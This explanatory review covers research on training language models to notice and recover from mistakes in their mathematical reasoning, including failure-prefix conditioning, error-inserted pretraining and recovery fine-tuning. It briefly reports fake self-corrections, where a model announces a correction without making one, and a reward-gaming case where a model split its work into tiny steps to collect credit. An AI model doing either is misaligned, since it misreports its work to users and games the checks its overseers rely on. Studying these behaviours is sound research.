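Rewarding abstention keeps some wrong answers out of a model's context, and developers can also train the model to recover from those it still writes. Without such training, models recover only some of the time. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted an error in a model's reasoning, removed the text after it, and had the model continue. The model fixed the error unprompted in 27 percent of continuations.

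*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models and found that noticing an error is the harder part of recovering from it. But even when the experimenters located the error for them, the models solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems. Training therefore has to teach a model both to notice a mistake and to find another approach.

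### Mistakes followed by corrections

After their snowballing experiments, Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. They had seen GPT-4 admit and revise an early mistake in a few cases and hoped training would make this more common, but they did not test the idea.

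Ordinary text contains few examples of errors being corrected, because writers who spot an error usually delete it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore added errors and corrections to the pretraining data. They used computer-generated word problems in which each step names a quantity and calculates it from quantities already known. Before some steps, they inserted the name of a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a token meaning "go back". Inserting errors with a probability of one half at each step raised accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78 to 94 percent. The model trained with errors used the same number of training tokens as the model trained without them, so it trained on fewer problems.

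Training on data with inserted errors did not make the models prone to errors. When the data had a 20 percent chance of an inserted error, the models went back to correct a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. They also performed about equally well whether or not the wrong words were excluded from the training loss.

Detecting these errors was much easier than correcting them. In a model that had seen only correct solutions, a probe could detect with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, although it caught only about 60 percent of the model's mistakes. When software used a detector of this kind to go back and resample, accuracy on another set of hard problems rose only from 78 to 80 percent. Pretraining on errors and corrections raised it to 95 percent. Fine-tuning only a small number of added parameters did not teach a model to correct itself if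 its pretraining data had contained no errors. Full fine-tuning did, but it required as much computation as pretraining.

In these problems the model only has to take back the name of a quantity, before it has calculated or claimed anything. It could be much harder to withdraw an answer after a paragraph of arguing for it.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a complete solution to each maths problem, then told it that the solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second, because it corrected 4.6 percent of its answers but changed 15.8 percent from right to wrong. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions mostly taught it to leave its answers alone. It then corrected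 5.4 percent and changed 3.6 percent from right to wrong. The fine-tuned model was also better at correcting the original model's mistakes than its own.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practises on its own current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for improving between the two attempts, so that the model couldn't earn as much reward by perfecting its first answer and never changing it. The second attempt had been 11.2 percentage points worse than the first, and after training it was about 4.4 points better. Nearly three-quarters of that 15.6-point improvement came from removing the harm that second attempts had done.

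### Practising from a rare failure

Newer methods train the model to recover in the middle of its reasoning, without a second prompt. One such method, failure-prefix conditioning (January 2026), began as a way to get more out of easy training problems. Reinforcement learning works by comparing right and wrong attempts, so it gains little from easy problems, which a good model rarely gets wrong.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each of 7,500 competition problems 128 times. The researchers selected 2,147 problems that it had solved 121 to 127 times and took one failed attempt at each. They cut each failed attempt off at nine points, from 10 to 90 percent of its length in steps of 10, and sampled 32 continuations of each resulting prefix. For each problem, they kept the prefix whose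 share of correct continuations was closest to half. During training, the model wrote 16 continuations of that prefix and earned a point for each one that reached the right answer.

If a continuation succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p):

at p = 0.97: 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03

at p = 0.50: 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

The model learns nothing when all 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward, as with groups of responses that all abstain. This happens in 61 percent of groups when the chance of success, p, is 0.97, but only about once in 33,000 groups when p is 0.5. The common form of this training divides rewards by their standard deviation, which gives each problem a weight of √(p(1 − p)). Starting from the failed attempt lowers p from 0.97 to 0.5 and so raises the weight from 0.17 to 0.5.

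Training with wrong beginnings raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems reached only 40.7 percent, and on all 7,500 it reached 40.9. But ordinary training on 2,147 new problems that the model could solve about half the time reached 44.0 percent, or 44.4 with a longer response limit. The wrong beginnings were therefore about as useful as harder problems.

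The researchers generated 3.3 billion tokens to identify the nearly solved problems and another 1.9 billion to choose where to cut the failed attempts. They estimate that simpler sampling would reduce the total to about 0.75 billion. Cutting every failed attempt halfway through, without measuring success rates, worked almost as well, at 44.3 percent.

### Three other sources of wrong beginnings

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, took the wrong beginnings from a weaker model. They collected failed solutions from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and had stronger Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion, continue from them. At first the stronger model sees none of the failed solution. After each round of 16 attempts, the software adjusts the share ρ that it shows:

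new ρ = ρ + 0.2 × (a − 0.75)

Here a is the share of attempts that succeeded, and ρ stays between 0 and 0.5. If 15 of the 16 attempts succeed, the model gets about 4 percent more of the failed solution next time, and if only 8 succeed, it gets 5 percent less. Each problem has its own ρ, so the difficulty adjusts to the model's progress on that problem.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, used ordinary fine-tuning. They cut a model's failed attempts in half, sampled five continuations from each, and kept those that reached the right answer. The model then trained to reproduce these successful continuations by minimising

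L(θ) = − Σⱼ log P_θ(ỹⱼ | x, y_<t, ỹ_<ⱼ)

In this formula, x is the problem, y_<t is the first half of the failed attempt, and ỹ is the continuation that succeeded. The sum covers only the tokens of ỹ, so the model reads y_<t as context but isn't trained to write it. Ye and colleagues found this precaution unnecessary in pretraining.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (December 2025), Amjith, Dusad and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a mixture of correct and flawed beginnings of solutions to 500 problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed beginnings, each a first step with exactly one mistake, either in the calculation or in the reasoning. One such step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, when the correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n.

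The table compares these methods with ordinary training. Each row gives average accuracy on that study's own tests, so the rows can't be compared with one another. These tests didn't give the model a wrong start.

| Method and model size (parameters) | Before training | Ordinary training | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-prefix conditioning, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 40.7% | 44.5% |
| Weaker model's errors, 4 billion | 26.6% | 39.6% | 42.2% |
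| Weaker model's errors, 8 billion | 29.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Successful recoveries, 7 billion | 42.7% | 45.4% | 46.9% |
| Successful recoveries, 14 billion | 52.4% | 55.0% | 56.4% |
| One planted error, 4 billion | 31% | 41% | 41% |

Except for failure-prefix conditioning, these methods improve much less on ordinary training than on the model before any of this training. For instance, Chen and colleagues highlight a rise from 30.0 to 37.5 percent on AIME 2025 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but fine-tuning on the same number of correct solutions reached 34.7 percent.

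### Harder practice or a new skill?

A wrong start makes a problem harder, and practice on harder problems can improve a model's mathematics without teaching it to recover from mistakes. The results for failure-prefix conditioning fit this explanation, since training on new problems of suitable difficulty helped just as much.

The experiments with a weaker model's errors support the same conclusion. When Xu and colleagues showed the 4-billion-parameter model a fixed 20 percent of each failed solution and didn't adjust the difficulty, it reached about 40.1 percent, only half a point above ordinary training. When they replaced the failed solutions with random tokens, which contain no conclusion to give up, the model still reached 40.5 percent and achieved about a third of the full gain. With errors it had made itself before training, the model did hardly better, at 40.7 percent.

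The training budgets weren't quite equal either. Xu and colleagues matched the number of training steps and attempts, but their model's responses averaged 1,843 tokens during training, compared with 974 in ordinary training, and each step took 37 percent longer. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. The failure-prefix researchers checked a similar problem by counting the prefix towards the response limit, and average accuracy hardly changed, from 44.5 to 44.3 percent.

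Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 recoveries in one arm and 6,000 ordinary correct solutions in the other. The recoveries could come only from problems that the model had failed at least once, while the ordinary solutions could also come from problems it always solved. The recovery arm therefore probably contained harder problems, which could explain some of its advantage of about 1.4 points. Using the same problems in both arms, with one recovery and one ordinary correct solution for each, would remove this difference.

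Chen and colleagues also argue that recovery data keeps helping as the dataset grows, while correct solutions stop helping. With correct solutions alone, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3 to 30.0 percent as the data grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples. Training on the largest recovery dataset raised accuracy to 43.3 percent, but that dataset included a second round of recoveries, collected from problems where the first round had failed. Without the second round, accuracy was 40.0 percent in the 8,000-example experiment and 33.3 percent in the 10,000-example one, which looks much like the decline with correct solutions.

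### Do the trained models recover more often?

Higher accuracy from a blank start doesn't show whether a model can recover from a wrong one, so the failure-prefix researchers also had each model continue from the beginnings of its own wrong and correct attempts. As the wrong prefix grew from 10 to 90 percent of an attempt, the two models trained on failure prefixes lost accuracy more slowly than the others. The table shows accuracy when the prefix was 30 percent of an attempt.

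| Training | No prefix | Wrong attempt | Correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary, same problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, harder problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, chosen by success rate | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, all cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The models in the third and fourth rows were about equally accurate without a prefix, but a wrong beginning lowered accuracy by 16.9 points for the one trained on harder problems and by only 6.5 points for the one trained on failure prefixes. Better mathematical ability can't explain that difference, so failure-prefix training seems to have made the model's final answer depend less on how its response begins.

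Each model continued from its own failures, so the beginnings differed between models. Training may have changed the kinds of mistakes a model makes or moved them later in the response. Some beginnings may not have contained a mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88 percent of 3,000 failed attempts by other models began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came after 34 percent of the steps. To measure recovery alone, researchers could give every model the same wrong beginnings and mark where the first error occurs.

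The test with planted errors gave every model the same 100 problems, each with the same flawed first step. Amjith and colleagues' model got 24 percent right, compared with 19 percent after ordinary training and 20 percent before any training. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the five-point lead over ordinary training could easily be chance, as the researchers acknowledge. Ordinary training had raised accuracy on clean problems by 10 points but did not improve it on flawed ones. This agrees with the failure-prefix results, where getting better at mathematics did not improve recovery either. Even the model trained on flawed steps scored 17 points lower on flawed problems than on clean ones.

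Throughout training, Xu and colleagues measured how much lower the model's accuracy was with a wrong beginning than without one. For the weaker model's errors, the gap averaged 6.9 points over the first 1,200 steps and 3.9 points over the last 200 of those steps. For errors the model itself had made before training, the gap averaged 14.9 points and 2.2 points over the same periods. The model's own old errors were the most harmful at first, but their effect shrank faster. Ordinary improvement on the training problems may account for part of the decline in both gaps, because the experiment had no comparison model trained without wrong beginnings.

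Chen and colleagues rely on the words their model uses as evidence that it corrects itself. On AIME 2024, it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. This evidence is weak, because a model can announce a correction without making one. *FoE* (2026) describes tests that inserted a sign that an early step was wrong. In a reasoning model's first solution to a problem, 67.1 percent of its reactions to this sign were true corrections and 32.4 percent were fake ones. In later solutions within the same response, 64.2 percent were fake corrections and 31.1 percent were refusals to correct the error.

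Grading the corrections themselves would be more reliable. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) does this by classifying each backtrack as invalid, valid, correct or perfect. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the model labels each step as a normal step, an error detection or a fix, so a reader can compare each fix with the step it replaces.

### Giving up a stated answer

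One of Xu and colleagues' examples does show a model abandoning an explicit conclusion. A school has between 150 and 200 students, and when one is absent, the rest can form six equal groups. The task is to find the sum of all possible enrolments. The weaker model found only 193 and 199 and gave the sum as 392. The trained model wrote "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", found all nine possible numbers, and gave the correct answer, 1,575.

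In another example, the beginning reduced the problem to a cubic equation and then tried one possible root after another, although the question asked only for the sums of the coordinates. The trained model stopped searching for roots and read the sum off the coefficients. This was a useful change of method, but the model had no false conclusion to withdraw. Xu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't show how a model with ordinary training would have continued.

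Like the earlier prefix experiments, these tests don't separate the effect of a stated answer from the effects of false premises and slow methods. An experimenter could take a correct partial solution, add either a true or a false statement of the final answer, and have both the recovery-trained model and the ordinary model continue. If recovery training had taught the model to give up unsupported answers, it would drop the false statement more often than the ordinary model but keep the true one just as often. A model that had only become better at mathematics would also do better with no statement. A model that had learned to distrust any beginning would redo the work even after a true statement.

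*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from corrections that a model makes on doubt alone. The second kind was largely absent except in reasoning models. Stated answers may also be hard to give up because a model that consistently defends a wrong answer may never write the contradiction that would prompt a correction.

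### The risk to correct beginnings

Recovery training could make a model abandon good work. The failure-prefix paper describes a mild trade-off of this kind. A correct start raised accuracy by 20.0 points in the model without this training, but by only about 12 points in the models trained on failure prefixes.

Some of this trade-off follows from arithmetic. As in the earlier calculation for failed and successful openings, a model's accuracies after wrong and after correct attempts must average to its overall success rate, p. If p is 0.5, the two accuracies add up to 1, so a model that improves from 0.35 to 0.45 after wrong beginnings, with no change in p, must drop from 0.65 to 0.55 after correct ones. (The figures in the table add up to more than 1 because they average over problems of different difficulty.) We would therefore expect any model whose answers depend less on how it starts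 to benefit less from correct beginnings, so the smaller benefit doesn't establish that the model distrusts correct work. Establishing that would require having the trained and untrained models continue from the same correct beginnings.

Training only on correct beginnings doesn't seem to help. When Xu and colleagues trained models on correct partial solutions from the weaker model, average accuracy was 36.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 39.6 percent for the 8-billion one, both about 3 points below ordinary training. They conclude that their gains come from learning to recover from errors. But a correct beginning also makes a problem easier, which moves p towards 1 and weakens the learning signal, so the result fits equally well with the explanation that harder practice helps.

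Ordinary reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because it discourages every step of a failed attempt, including the correct ones. Liu and colleagues used a separate model to find the first wrong step and gave half a point of credit to the work before it. In three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with ordinary training. In an early version of the method, the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which increased the amount of text that earned credit. Withholding credit from the last stretch before the error largely stopped this.

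Liu and colleagues also continued from the correct beginnings of failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems. On 8 of the 30 problems, the model had failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once from one of these beginnings. They take this as a sign that the model often has the knowledge it needs but follows a wrong line of reasoning. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each beginning, which allows up to 1,024 further attempts per problem, so some of the successes may be due to the extra attempts.

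### Outside mathematics

Practice on mathematics alone brought small gains in other subjects. Compared with fine-tuning on correct solutions, Chen and colleagues' method improved scores on a programming test by 1.5 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 in the 14-billion one. On graduate-level science questions, the gains were 0.6 and 0.9. On BBEH, a difficult test of general reasoning, Xu and colleagues' method scored lower than ordinary training in the smaller model (10.7 percent versus 11.1) but higher in the larger one (15.4 percent versus 10.6).

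The largest gain came in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Xu and colleagues had a weak model make the first moves and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to continue from there. The trained model completed 96.3 percent of tasks in familiar settings and 88.1 percent in new ones, compared with 80.7 and 79.9 percent after ordinary training. A bad start in this game means wasted moves or misplaced objects, so the agent has to repair a situation rather than withdraw a claim.

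Safety training comes closer to teaching models to retract what they have written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), researchers trained a model to stop partway through an unsafe response and start again. The abandoned text stayed in the model's context, but the new response was almost always safe. Amjith and colleagues took their idea from RECAP, a 2025 method that trains models to recover from flawed reasoning about safety and makes them harder to manipulate into harmful answers. An unsafe beginning is usually easier to recognise than a subtle mathematical error, and the model can replace it with a refusal rather than a correct solution.

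Google DeepMind and Meta, which both develop leading models, have published work on correcting errors. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemini, and Meta researchers took part in the pretraining experiments. Both studies date from 2024, and neither describes how the companies train their current models. The researchers who developed the failure-prefix method expect it to help the strongest models most, which have the fewest unsolved training problems left, but they tested it only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.
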